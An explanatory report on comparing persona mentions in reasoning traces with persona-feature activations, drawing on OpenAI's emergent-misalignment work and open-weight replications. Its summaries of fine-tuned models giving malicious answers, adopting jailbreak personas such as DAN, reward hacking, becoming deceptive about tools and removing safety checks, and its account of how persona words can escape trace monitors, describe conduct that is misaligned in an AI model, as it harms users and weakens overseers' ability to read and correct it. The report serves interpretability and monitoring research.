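# Comparing persona mentions in reasoning traces with persona-feature activations

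## Reasoning traces, personas and the two signals to be compared

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before giving a final answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is ordinary text, and it sometimes mentions who is supposed to be speaking, such as ChatGPT or a "bad boy persona". Researchers have also found patterns of numerical activity inside language models that rise and fall with the character a model is portraying. There are therefore two signals of persona for a single trace, the words and the network's activity while producing them, and they may disagree.

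### How a trace comes about

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one and appends it to the sequence. The network then runs again on the longer sequence. The model generates both the reasoning trace and the final answer this way.

The philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two routes that information takes inside the network. The first runs upward through the layers at a single token position. The token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads and updates it. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is the "activation" there. The second route runs across token positions. At each layer, components called attention heads let the current position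 fetch information that the network computed and stored at earlier ones. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier positions feeding the prediction made at token 101, each carrying 128 numbers.

Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at position 200 depends on tokens 1 to 200 and helps set the probabilities for token 201. If the phrase "bad boy persona" first appears in a trace at position 201, it cannot have caused a persona pattern that is already strong at position 200. From position 201 onward, the pattern may simply be a response to the word "bad", and this one-position difference accounts for much of the difficulty in comparing the two records.

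Activations also affect text generated much later. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, another open-weight model, had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the stored activations at the model's own past turns without changing the transcript. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a language model. This small experiment on one model, which they call preliminary, suggests that a character persists partly through activations left by earlier text. Apart from small numerical noise, those activations are completely determined by the prompt, the trace so far and the fixed weights. But they can show how the network interpreted the text, which a reader cannot see from the text alone.

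### Personas and persona mentions

A persona is a character or role with consistent traits that a model can portray, such as a pirate, a strict reviewer, or the helpful assistant that a chatbot portrays by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer questions as each of 275 roles, from *gamer* to *hive*, and compared the resulting activations. The roles differed mainly along a line from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. The default assistant is therefore one persona among others, and even a trace in which nothing odd happens has a persona.

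Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" more narrowly, for stable profiles of belief and disposition that a model returns to across unrelated contexts. On their account, a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. The wider sense suits a comparison with traces better, since a trace may mention either a shallow role or a deeper character, but their distinction between the two matters when trace mentions and feature activations disagree.

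A persona mention is a span of tokens in the trace that names or describes a persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives examples from the traces of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after training that rewarded bad answers: "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona", and "DAN", short for Do Anything Now, a character that users invoke to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. In an adopted mention, the model takes the persona as its own. The invented lines "I'll answer as DAN" and "the user wants DAN, but I should decline" both contain a mention, but only the first contains an adopted one.

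### Latents and persona vectors

Researchers commonly use two tools to study activations. The first is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a very large dictionary. Each component, called a latent, has a direction in activation space and an activation value, usually zero, at every token. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues built for OpenAI's GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, none of them labeled. Researchers work out what a latent tracks by reading the texts on which it is most active and by steering, which means adding its direction to the activations during generation and seeing how the output changes.

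One latent in that dictionary responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows it active on wartime airmen laughing about the people they shot at and on a schemer in fan fiction. Steering with it makes the model answer like a comic-book villain. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent, and this report uses it as the standard example of a persona latent. They also observed that many latents of this family are context latents, which stay active over long passages that share some property, often on tokens with no obvious link to the concept. A persona latent may therefore not spike on the word "persona".

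The second instrument, the persona vector, starts from a trait the researcher has already chosen. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues follow a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They prompt a model to "respond like a strategic planner", prompt it again not to plan or outline, and average the activations over each set of responses. The difference between the two averages is the vector for planning. Projecting the activation at each token onto that vector gives a score for how far the network leans toward the trait at that token. Lu and colleagues compute their Assistant Axis similarly, by subtracting the average activation for the other roles from the average for the default assistant.

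Either way, the result is a persona signal, a series with one value per token that can be aligned with the text. The two methods fail in different ways. An SAE can find a direction that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to interpret it and may do so badly. A persona vector has a name from the start, but it gives a value at every token, even where the trait is irrelevant.

### Why the records might agree, and why they might not

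*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the view on which agreement between the two signals would be least surprising. A network trained to predict books, articles and forum threads has to model the people in them, so pre-training gives it a large repertoire of characters. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the network into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite models that were trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then behaved badly in many other ways, as though training had favoured the sort of character who would have the habit. They also note that SAEs trained on a model before post-training typically still work on it afterwards. In further support, Lu and colleagues found that the main persona axes were nearly identical when they passed Gemma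 2 27B's role-playing text through the version of that model without post-training.

If that is right, a persona mention in a trace draws on the same internal representation of a character that drives the behaviour, and the persona signal should change with it. However, Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat the chain of thought as part of the Assistant's behaviour or as a computation that helps to simulate the Assistant. They also concede that representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward their view. They acknowledge too that a small share of features seem to be specific to post-trained models.

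They also don't claim that characters explain everything. They describe a range of pictures, from an "operating system" that neutrally simulates the Assistant to a "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to run. Their example of a router is a model that developers train to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a sincere character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, no character has a reason to write "I will conceal this", so a reader of the trace would find no sign of deception, though a persona signal might still register the switch.

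Alternatively, persona words may be only a learned style. Training shapes whole outputs, and a phrase like "as ChatGPT, I should" could become a convention, like "Dear Sir" in a letter. A mention would then be evidence about the training and hardly any about the state of the network. The nearest experimental support comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which used linear probes, simple classifiers on activations, to separate statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false. Under an induced persona, the models gave answers that suited the character, while their representations of the facts stayed largely unchanged. Deeper character training began to shift those representations, most clearly in the larger model. But the probes measured truth, not persona, and a model could represent its character strongly without changing how it represents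 the facts, so the result is compatible with the style view but does little to establish it.

### Four cases

Given one persona, such as the villain, and one signal that tracks it reasonably well, any stretch of a reasoning trace falls into one of four cases.

When mention and activation occur together, the trace contains something like "I'll play the bad boy here" and the persona latent is highly active around those words. The natural reading is that the words reflect the state of the network, but the latent may only be responding to the vocabulary, in which case it would be just as active on a magazine article about bad boys. The prompt may also cause both. A user's request for a villain can raise the activation and put the word into the trace without either causing the other.

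The style view predicts persona mentions with a flat signal. The signal should also stay flat when the model is quoting the user or declining to adopt the persona. A shallow role might look similar. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which the helpful assistant still refuses harmful requests while role-playing Voldemort, but a model with the character more deeply induced does not. Sometimes the signal will be flat because the researcher has picked the wrong layer or latent.

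Activation without a mention could mean that the model is portraying the character without naming it, or equally that the direction is tracking someone else. In another small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near its default persona during its own turns only, and the readings along the Assistant Axis during the user's turns hardly changed. They infer that the axis represents the user while the model processes the user's text. Reasoning traces often discuss the user, so activations there could also reflect the user rather than the model's persona. Herrmann and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which directions for exploring and analysing stayed active in a model whose text showed little of either. They leave open whether the model was exploring and analysing without expressing it or the directions were imprecise measures.

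The last case, neither, presumably makes up most of a typical trace. It suggests that the villain is absent or that both measures missed him. These stretches still have to be counted, because they help show whether mentions and the signal coincide only by chance. If the signal is high in nine stretches out of ten, mentions will coincide with it nine times in ten by chance, and this can only be discovered by checking the stretches without mentions. The classification also depends on the persona. A stretch in which the model writes that it is ChatGPT is "neither" for the villain but a mention for the Assistant.

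### What a comparison has to answer

Wang and colleagues reported both persona mentions in reasoning traces and persona-latent activations, but the traces came from o3-mini and the latents from GPT-4o. Their results therefore cannot establish, for a single trace, whether mentions and activation coincide more often than expected by chance, which comes first, or how often either occurs without the other.

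Research on tool use suggests that a model's decision can precede its reasoning trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could decode whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering along the decision direction flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often rationalised the new choice. This doesn't settle whether a persona can also be in place before the trace names it, because choosing a tool is a discrete decision, while a character is spread over everything the model writes.

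The answers matter because people read traces to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI says this is useful with current reasoning models but warns that it may not remain so. Readers can treat a phrase like "bad boy persona" as a warning only if the signal is usually high when such words appear. To take reassurance from a trace without them, readers need evidence that the words usually appear when the signal is high. Suppose the villain's signal is high in 100 stretches, and he is mentioned in five of those and nowhere else. Every mention would then correctly indicate a high signal, but a monitor that searched the text for persona words would miss the other 95 stretches.

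## The OpenAI finding that put the two signals side by side

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training that Marks and colleagues cite in support of their view. Betley and colleagues had discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on insecure code. Wang and colleagues released their explanation in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used both persona mentions and persona latents as evidence for it, but did not set out to compare the two.

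### Persona mentions in o3-mini's traces

The mentions come from experiments on o3-mini with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a grader scores the model's own answers. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law and car maintenance, and another rewarded accurate ones. Wang and colleagues ran the experiments on the ordinary o3-mini and on a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained without safety data. To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the replies for malice or encouragement of illegal acts. Rewarding inaccurate answers made both versions misaligned, the helpful-only one more so.

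The training method affects how we should interpret the traces. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by someone else, so it might copy a persona from them. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for its own answers. Nobody gave o3-mini a trace containing "bad boy persona" to imitate, so the phrase must have come from its earlier training. The rewards could still have turned the phrase into a habit, as the style view would predict.

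Wang and colleagues write that, before this training, o3-mini "often" invoked its role as ChatGPT while considering an answer. OpenAI's summary of the work uses "sometimes", and neither text includes a count. The summary also describes the retrained model as having "misremembered" its role. This is a natural interpretation of the words in the trace, but nobody measured what the network represented when it produced them.

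Wang and colleagues used a second copy of o3-mini to judge, yes or no, whether each trace referred to a persona other than ChatGPT. Models rewarded for bad advice produced substantially more such traces than models rewarded for good advice. But the plotted rates all lie between roughly 3 and 8 percent, so more than nine in ten traces from even the worst model named no other persona. Models with nothing wrong with them, including the original o3-mini, still named one in a few percent of traces.

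A single yes-or-no verdict per trace also leaves out most of the information needed for a comparison with activations. It doesn't show where the mention occurs, so there is no token at which to look up an activation. It doesn't distinguish personas the model adopts from those it only mentions, so a trace that brought up DAN only to reject the persona would presumably have counted as a yes.

### How they found the toxic persona latent

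o3-mini plays no part in the other half of the work. For that, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which answers without first writing a reasoning trace. They fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 questions and answers, covering code and eight subjects of advice, with correct and incorrect versions of each.

The OpenAI researchers trained their sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the GPT-4o base model, the version before any chat training, because they expected the important representations to form in pre-training. The SAE covers the residual stream at the middle layer, and at most 64 of its latents can be active at any token.

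They then looked for latents that fine-tuning had changed, a method they call model diffing. They ran the model on the 44 evaluation questions before and after fine-tuning and averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens, leaving out the system message. The shift for latent *i* is

Δ*ᵢ* = (mean activation of *i* after fine-tuning) − (mean activation of *i* before).

The OpenAI researchers ranked the latents by this shift, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength for each so that at most 10 percent of the output was incoherent. Ten of these latents had the strongest effect.

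The toxic persona latent is numbered #10 because its activation had the tenth-largest rise. It had the strongest effect in steering, raising GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. The next strongest, #89, tracks sarcastic bad advice and raised the score to 43 percent, and several of the others also concern sarcasm or satire. This complicates any comparison with traces, since it isn't obvious whether a mention of a "bad boy persona" should be matched with the toxic persona latent or with one of the sarcasm or satire latents. The latents' relative activation also varied with the training data. A latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and one for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice.

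To test one possible explanation for why training on bad car advice strengthens a villainous persona, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning, toward latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every correct set. Portraying a nastier character is therefore an easy way for the network to fit bad advice. If the same thing happened in o3-mini, it would explain the new personas in the traces.

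### How closely latent #10 follows personas

A latent that seems to represent villains might only represent nasty content. To check, Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its restrictions, and 15,000 harmless instructions. Some jailbreaks tell the model to become an unrestricted character, while others present the forbidden request as part of, for example, a history project. The researchers had o3-mini identify the prompts that described a transgressive persona in detail, and they scored each prompt by its highest activation of latent #10.

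The scores separated persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The 0.93 is more informative because both groups in that comparison were attempts to get round the model's restrictions, and the main difference between them was the persona.

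This test measured the latent while GPT-4o was reading a user's prompt, and such prompts are full of persona words. A latent that tracked descriptions of wicked characters would score as well as one that tracked the character GPT-4o was about to play. Distinguishing the two requires further tests, both on text that contains persona words when GPT-4o isn't playing the character and on text that lacks them when it is.

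The peak score also doesn't show where in the prompt the peak occurred. Many of these latents are context latents, and Wang and colleagues note that the highest activations of latent #10 often don't fall on the tokens most "diagnostic" of misalignment. Someone who measured the latent only at the words "bad boy" in a trace could therefore find a low value in a passage where the latent was very active overall.

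### Where the latent and the behaviour come apart

Across the models fine-tuned on OpenAI's synthetic data, the average increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In several other experiments, though, either the latent's activation or the misalignment score changed without the other.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, they began to see misalignment once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. Latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5 percent bad data, when measured misalignment was still 0 percent, and they propose using this latent as an early warning. The warning is early because it appears at a smaller share of bad data. The result doesn't concern the order of events within a single answer, so it can't show that the latent activates before the model mentions a persona.

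When the model trained on insecure code was retrained on correct health advice, its misalignment fell from 17.7 to 0.5 percent. Latent #10 also fell, but not all the way back to its starting level.

GPT-4o models fine-tuned on several human-written datasets showed the opposite mismatch. They gave some misaligned answers while latent #10 was only fairly weakly activated. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause for these answers, since they came mainly from models that had also become incoherent.

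OpenAI also trained o3-mini and GPT-4o to reward hack, or cheat their grader, on coding tasks. The main text reports that latent #10 was more active in a model trained this way, although that model scored 0 percent on the misalignment questions. The appendix shows that this measurement came from GPT-4o, but a reader of the main text could easily assume it came from a reasoning model. None of the latent activations reported in the paper come from a reasoning model. For o3-mini, the paper reports only that reward-hacking training made it more deceptive about tools it lacked and more willing to remove safety checks.

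### Why this is consistency and not co-occurrence

Wang and colleagues connect persona mentions to feature activations in one sentence, which calls their explanation "consistent with our observation" that misaligned reasoning models mention misaligned personas. The claim is fair, but later readers should not read more into it, because the study has no trace with both a mention and an activation.

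Even with both signals in one model, the model-diffing score would not have shown whether they occurred together, because averaging removes the timing. For example, in a hypothetical 1,000-token trace containing the phrase "bad boy persona", a latent with an activation of 0.1 throughout has a mean of 0.1. So does a latent with an activation of 5 on the twenty tokens around the phrase and 0 everywhere else. Both get the same score, although only the second is more active around the mention.

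Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned GPT-4o models from aligned ones using the average activation of the top latents on any single evaluation question, so the rise in misaligned models is present on nearly every question. Alternative personas appeared in fewer than one reasoning trace in ten. If both findings held within one reasoning model, activation without a mention would be the usual case. This inference combines results from two models and two training methods, and a raised average is not the same as a strongly active persona, so it justifies running the experiment but can't replace it.

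### A latent for the default assistant

Latent #10 has a counterpart for o3-mini's original character. In OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to look for the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Activation fell most in latent #-1, which he named the "assistant persona" latent. On web pages, it is most active on instructional prose that reminded him of ChatGPT's default tone. Steering with it brought every misaligned model below 1 percent misalignment, with under 1 percent of answers incoherent. The other latents that re-aligned the models also made them less coherent.

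Training on bad advice therefore strengthens the villain persona and also weakens the assistant persona. Dupré la Tour speculates that training a model into any new persona suppresses the default one. The weaker assistant persona matches the change in o3-mini's reasoning traces from mentioning ChatGPT to mentioning another persona, though again the latent comes from GPT-4o, not o3-mini.

In chats, latent #-1 is most active on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message, and no other latent in the dictionary is more active there. It is only slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt. The peak comes before the assistant has written anything, in every conversation, whether or not the reply goes on to name ChatGPT. A researcher comparing the latent with trace mentions would therefore always find that the latent came first, and would learn nothing from the order.

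### Replications in open-weight models

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat these measurements directly. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen trained SAEs for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and reported similar results in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt also found a persona direction in Qwen2.5 models that helps cause emergent misalignment.

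Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest replication, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned the same Llama and Qwen models, plus Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of the resulting answers were misaligned. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, which removes shifts due to the subject alone.

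In all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while latents for refusal, empathy and assistant identity fell. But most of the latents with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions and picked about 30 plausible candidates per model. A fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering, while latents drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never did. The size of a latent's shift did not predict how well it steered the model, so a latent that rises sharply during a trace may still have little influence on what the model does.

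Vetter and colleagues' strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, closely resembles #10. They labelled it "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", and steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. The steered answers took on the voice of a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant". This suggests a link between persona activations and persona mentions, because imposing the activation led the same model to describe itself in persona terms. But the self-descriptions appeared in final answers rather than reasoning traces, and the researchers did not count them.

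They also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the latents that caused misalignment. The top documents for the Gemma 3 latent were largely about dark fictional characters, and across latents, many top documents came from blogs and from fan pages describing such characters. So the latent is active on text about villains as well as when the model is steered into sounding like one, and a reasoning trace can contain either kind of text.

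Like Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues averaged activations over tokens. Their four chat models do not write a separate reasoning trace. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), Minegishi and colleagues applied SAEs to a reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B, as well as to Llama and Gemma models. They were studying a different question, and found that latents tied to misalignment-inducing data have directions close to those of latents tied to harmful behaviour. But anyone can read gpt-oss's reasoning trace and record its activations, so researchers outside OpenAI can collect both signals from the same tokens.

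## Marking persona mentions in a trace

To compare persona mentions with persona-feature activations in a model such as gpt-oss, a researcher first has to label where each trace mentions a persona, which persona it mentions, and whether the model takes that persona as its own. This means sorting the prompts, choosing a unit of text, defining the labels, deciding who applies them, and checking the results on a sample. All of this should happen before anyone looks at the activations, because many mentions are ambiguous and someone who had seen the activations could easily label those mentions to match.

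### Sorting the prompts

A prompt that asks for DAN can both put the name in the trace and raise the persona feature's activation. Mixing such prompts with ordinary ones can therefore make mentions and activations appear related even if they are unrelated within each group.

Suppose that 100 prompts name DAN. Of their traces, 80 mention DAN and 80 have a high signal, but the two are unrelated, so 64 traces have both. Another 100 prompts name nobody. Two of their traces mention DAN, and two others have a high signal. When the groups are pooled, the signal is high in 78 percent of traces that mention DAN and 15 percent of those that don't, although a mention makes practically no difference within either group.

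The remedy is to analyse the groups separately. Three groups work better than two because some prompts, such as Wang and colleagues' question about ruling the world, suggest a character without naming one. The system message counts as part of the prompt, since mentioning ChatGPT there can slightly activate the assistant latent. OpenAI found that the word "you" in a user's message can also slightly activate this latent.

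Prompts that neither name nor suggest a persona give the clearest evidence but the fewest mentions. At the rate reported for o3-mini (3 to 8 percent), 30 to 80 traces in a thousand would refer to a persona other than ChatGPT.

### Choosing the unit of text

The coarsest unit is the whole trace, which gets a single verdict, as in OpenAI's check on o3-mini. Researchers can use these verdicts to compare models or training runs, or compare each verdict with the trace's average or peak activation, but the verdicts don't show where in the trace a mention occurs. Whole traces are also the easiest to label consistently. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the authors read 100 traces and judged whether the model had mostly tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. Their Cohen's kappa (explained below) was 0.96, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect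 agreement.

Marking paragraphs suits context latents and lets a researcher test whether the signal is higher around a mention than elsewhere in the same trace. Marking sentences allows the same test at a finer grain, but one sentence can have two functions, as in "DAN would be fun here, but no." In *STOP* (2026), annotations by humans and by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on the main function of 88.9 percent of 463 trace segments. Most of the disagreements arose because the method had divided the text in a way that left some segments with several functions.

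To find out whether the persona signal rose before the words that mention the persona, a researcher needs to mark each mention as a token span with a recorded start and end. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* to mark steps in mathematical reasoning, such as recalling a formula. It also fits the per-token persona signals that Herrmann and colleagues compute. However, the result can depend on where the span starts. If the span in "I'll play the bad boy here" starts at "bad", the first three words count as earlier text, and a signal that rises on "play" would appear to come before the mention. The annotation instructions therefore need a rule, set in advance, for where spans start and end.

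Spans are the best default because they show which sentences, paragraphs and traces contain a mention, while labels on those larger units don't show exactly where the mention is. If a language model marks the mentions, it is safer to have it copy out the words with their surrounding sentence and let a program find the token positions.

### The labels

Each span needs two entries, the persona and the model's stance toward it. The lines in this table are invented.

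| Label | Example line | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | "Fine, I'll answer as DAN from here." | The model takes the persona as its own |
| Considered | "I could do this in the bad boy voice." | The model raises the option without deciding |
| Rejected | "I should not answer as DAN." | The model declines the persona |
| Quoted | "The user wrote 'you are DAN, free of all rules'." | The trace repeats words from the prompt |
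| Attributed | "The villain in this story would lie to her." | The persona belongs to the user or a fictional figure |
| Default assistant | "As ChatGPT, I should stay neutral." | The model refers to its ordinary role |
| Functional role | "Let me check that sum again." | The model checks or plans, and names no character |

A default-assistant mention is usually also an adopted mention, but it needs a separate count because the chatbot has that persona by default. The last row isn't strictly a persona mention, because the line neither names nor describes a character. The table includes it because some researchers treat such behaviour as evidence of several voices. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide traces among "perspectives". When they tried this method on human debates, it assigned about 73 percent of tokens to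 the right speaker.

Finding a mention is much easier than judging the model's stance toward it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), three language models agreed in 94.5 percent of traces on whether the reasoning mentioned a given concept. On whether the reasoning model believed in the concept, all three agreed in as few as 10.2 percent of traces from GPT 5.4 mini. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) had a similar problem with a kind of self-reference, a model's remarks that it is being tested. An automatic pipeline labeled these remarks genuine, hallucinated or absent, and a person who couldn't see the labels reread 40 traces. The person disagreed with the pipeline on four, all of which it had labeled genuine or hallucinated.

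"Considered" will probably be the least reliable label in the scheme. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a person and a language model labelled how traces treated a source. Their kappa was 0.74 for endorsing it and 0.75 for discounting it, but 0.46 for questioning it. Some of this disagreement comes from the task. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a reasoning chain was sycophantic, but their agreement with one another on the type of drift was only 0.35 to 0.46. It makes sense to decide beforehand how to merge the labels if they prove unreliable, for instance into "adopted" and "not adopted".

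Some spans will fit two labels, and if a rule tests the labels in a fixed order, that order can decide the result. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) sorted the reasoning failures of twelve models and found that half of the failures met more than one definition. Depending on which test came first, one category's share ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent. With personas, a rule that tests "adopted" before "quoted" would inflate the "adopted" count, which matters most. It is safer to record every label that applies, choose the tie-break in advance, and report how the counts change under a different one.

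### Word lists, model judges and human readers

A word list is a set of search patterns such as "as DAN", "persona" and "in character". It takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and returns exact positions. It also counts rejections, quotations and references to people named Dan as persona mentions. It misses descriptions such as "the version of me without rules", and it cannot detect roles that the model never states. *Echoing* (2025), a study of AI agents that slip into each other's roles in conversation, reports that their traces rarely contained lines like "As a customer agent, I should focus on...". *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used similar patterns to compare the traces of models given different personas, and warns that humans had not validated the counts.

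Classifiers trained on the surrounding words do better than a bare list. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested several on Hindi-English sentences that either used a slur or condemned it, with the slur masked. The best classified both sentences in a matched pair correctly 82 percent of the time. It classified every condemning sentence correctly but mislabeled 14 of 72 abusive ones as harmless. The equivalent error in a trace would be to miss adopted mentions.

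An LLM judge, a language model that labels text according to written instructions, can catch descriptions and use context. Its typical mistake is to confuse talking about something with doing it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) measured error rates of 12 to 16 percent on this distinction for hate speech and 14 to 37 percent for misinformation. Those models are old now, but *PersonaEval* (2025) still found judges much worse than humans at identifying which character was speaking in a dialogue. The judge's instructions should therefore explain the distinction. For a model that may be thinking about a particular word, the judge prompt in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the instruction that "it is not sufficient for the speaker to simply mention" the word.

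The judge also needs the prompt to distinguish quotations from the model's own words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave its judge only the reasoning, and had to add clarifying examples because ordinary remarks about assessing an answer could look like awareness of being tested.

Human readers are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and often disagree. Two annotators for *MR-Align* (2025) spent about 9 and 12 hours labelling the steps of reasoning traces. Their kappa was 0.51 when their sets of labels had to match exactly and 0.83 when one set could contain the other. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), agreement on reasoning models' traces was 0.29 at first and 0.48 after relabelling. Personas may be somewhat easier to label. Two people who assigned one of five personas to each of 198 agent responses for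 *Drift-Bench* (2026) reached 0.76, and they had the most trouble with the "intuitive" persona. But they chose from a known list and labelled complete responses, while a reader of traces has to find the mention first.

A broad word list and a judge should both propose spans. The judge should then label them, and people should check its work.

### Validating the judge

Two people label the same sample independently, and the researcher compares them with each other and with the judge, one label at a time. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because even raters who label at random will agree on many cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

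κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Take 200 candidate spans with these invented results:

| | Judge: adopted | Judge: not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: adopted | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Human: not adopted | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

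The human and the judge agree on 170 of 200 mentions, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance both would choose "adopted" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of cases and "not adopted" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so *p*ₑ is 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57, well below the raw agreement of 0.85. The individual counts are worth reporting too. If the human is right, two fifths of the mentions the judge labels "adopted" are mislabeled, and the judge misses a quarter of the mentions that were adopted.

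Kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is rare, as persona mentions are. In *AVCORP* (2026), two annotators passed all 200 traces on one criterion and a judge passed 199. Each annotator agreed with the judge on 199 traces, but kappa was 0 because chance alone would have produced the same agreement. *AVCORP* therefore also reports an adjusted score called PABAK, which for two labels equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 and is 0.99 here. But PABAK can be misleadingly high when a label is rare. If 5 percent of sentences contain a mention, a judge that never marks anything scores 0.90.

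Because mentions are rare, researchers often oversample the traces that the judge has flagged. The validation set for *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* had 35 traces that the judge had marked positive and 15 that it had marked negative. A human agreed with the judge on 47 of the 50, including all 15 negatives. This sample is useful for estimating false alarms but provides very little information about misses. If 2 percent of negatives contained a mention, a sample of 15 would still include none about three times in four, and 10,000 negatives would include 200 missed mentions. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. The 40 traces in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* gave a kappa of 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.59 to 0.95.

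A judge that agrees well with people on one label may not do so on another. Beesetty's judge agreed with native speakers at 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but at only 0.09 on whether the model had noticed a detail and then dropped it. The speakers applied that second label fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.66 between them. When Beesetty gave the same judge the speakers' instructions word for word, its agreement with one group of them rose from 0.15 to 0.64. A low kappa may therefore only mean that the judge's prompt is poor, so rewriting the prompt is worth trying before giving up on the label. The final score should then come from a fresh sample.

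Span annotation needs a separate measure of agreement on where the mentions are. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 among three language models for its broadest labels, on 523 spans of agent records. It counts only spans that all three models had marked, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement on location.

People who check a judge should not see its labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the reviewer could see the automatic labels and approved them all in one step for 67 of 90 traces, which the paper acknowledges favours agreement. The activations should also be hidden, from both the judge and the people checking it. Anyone who knows that the villain latent peaks at "I could go darker here" will be inclined to label it an adopted mention, and the labels will then agree with the activations because they are partly based on them. Rereading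 only the passages with high activations has a similar effect, because it finds missed mentions only there.

### What labelling errors do to the comparison

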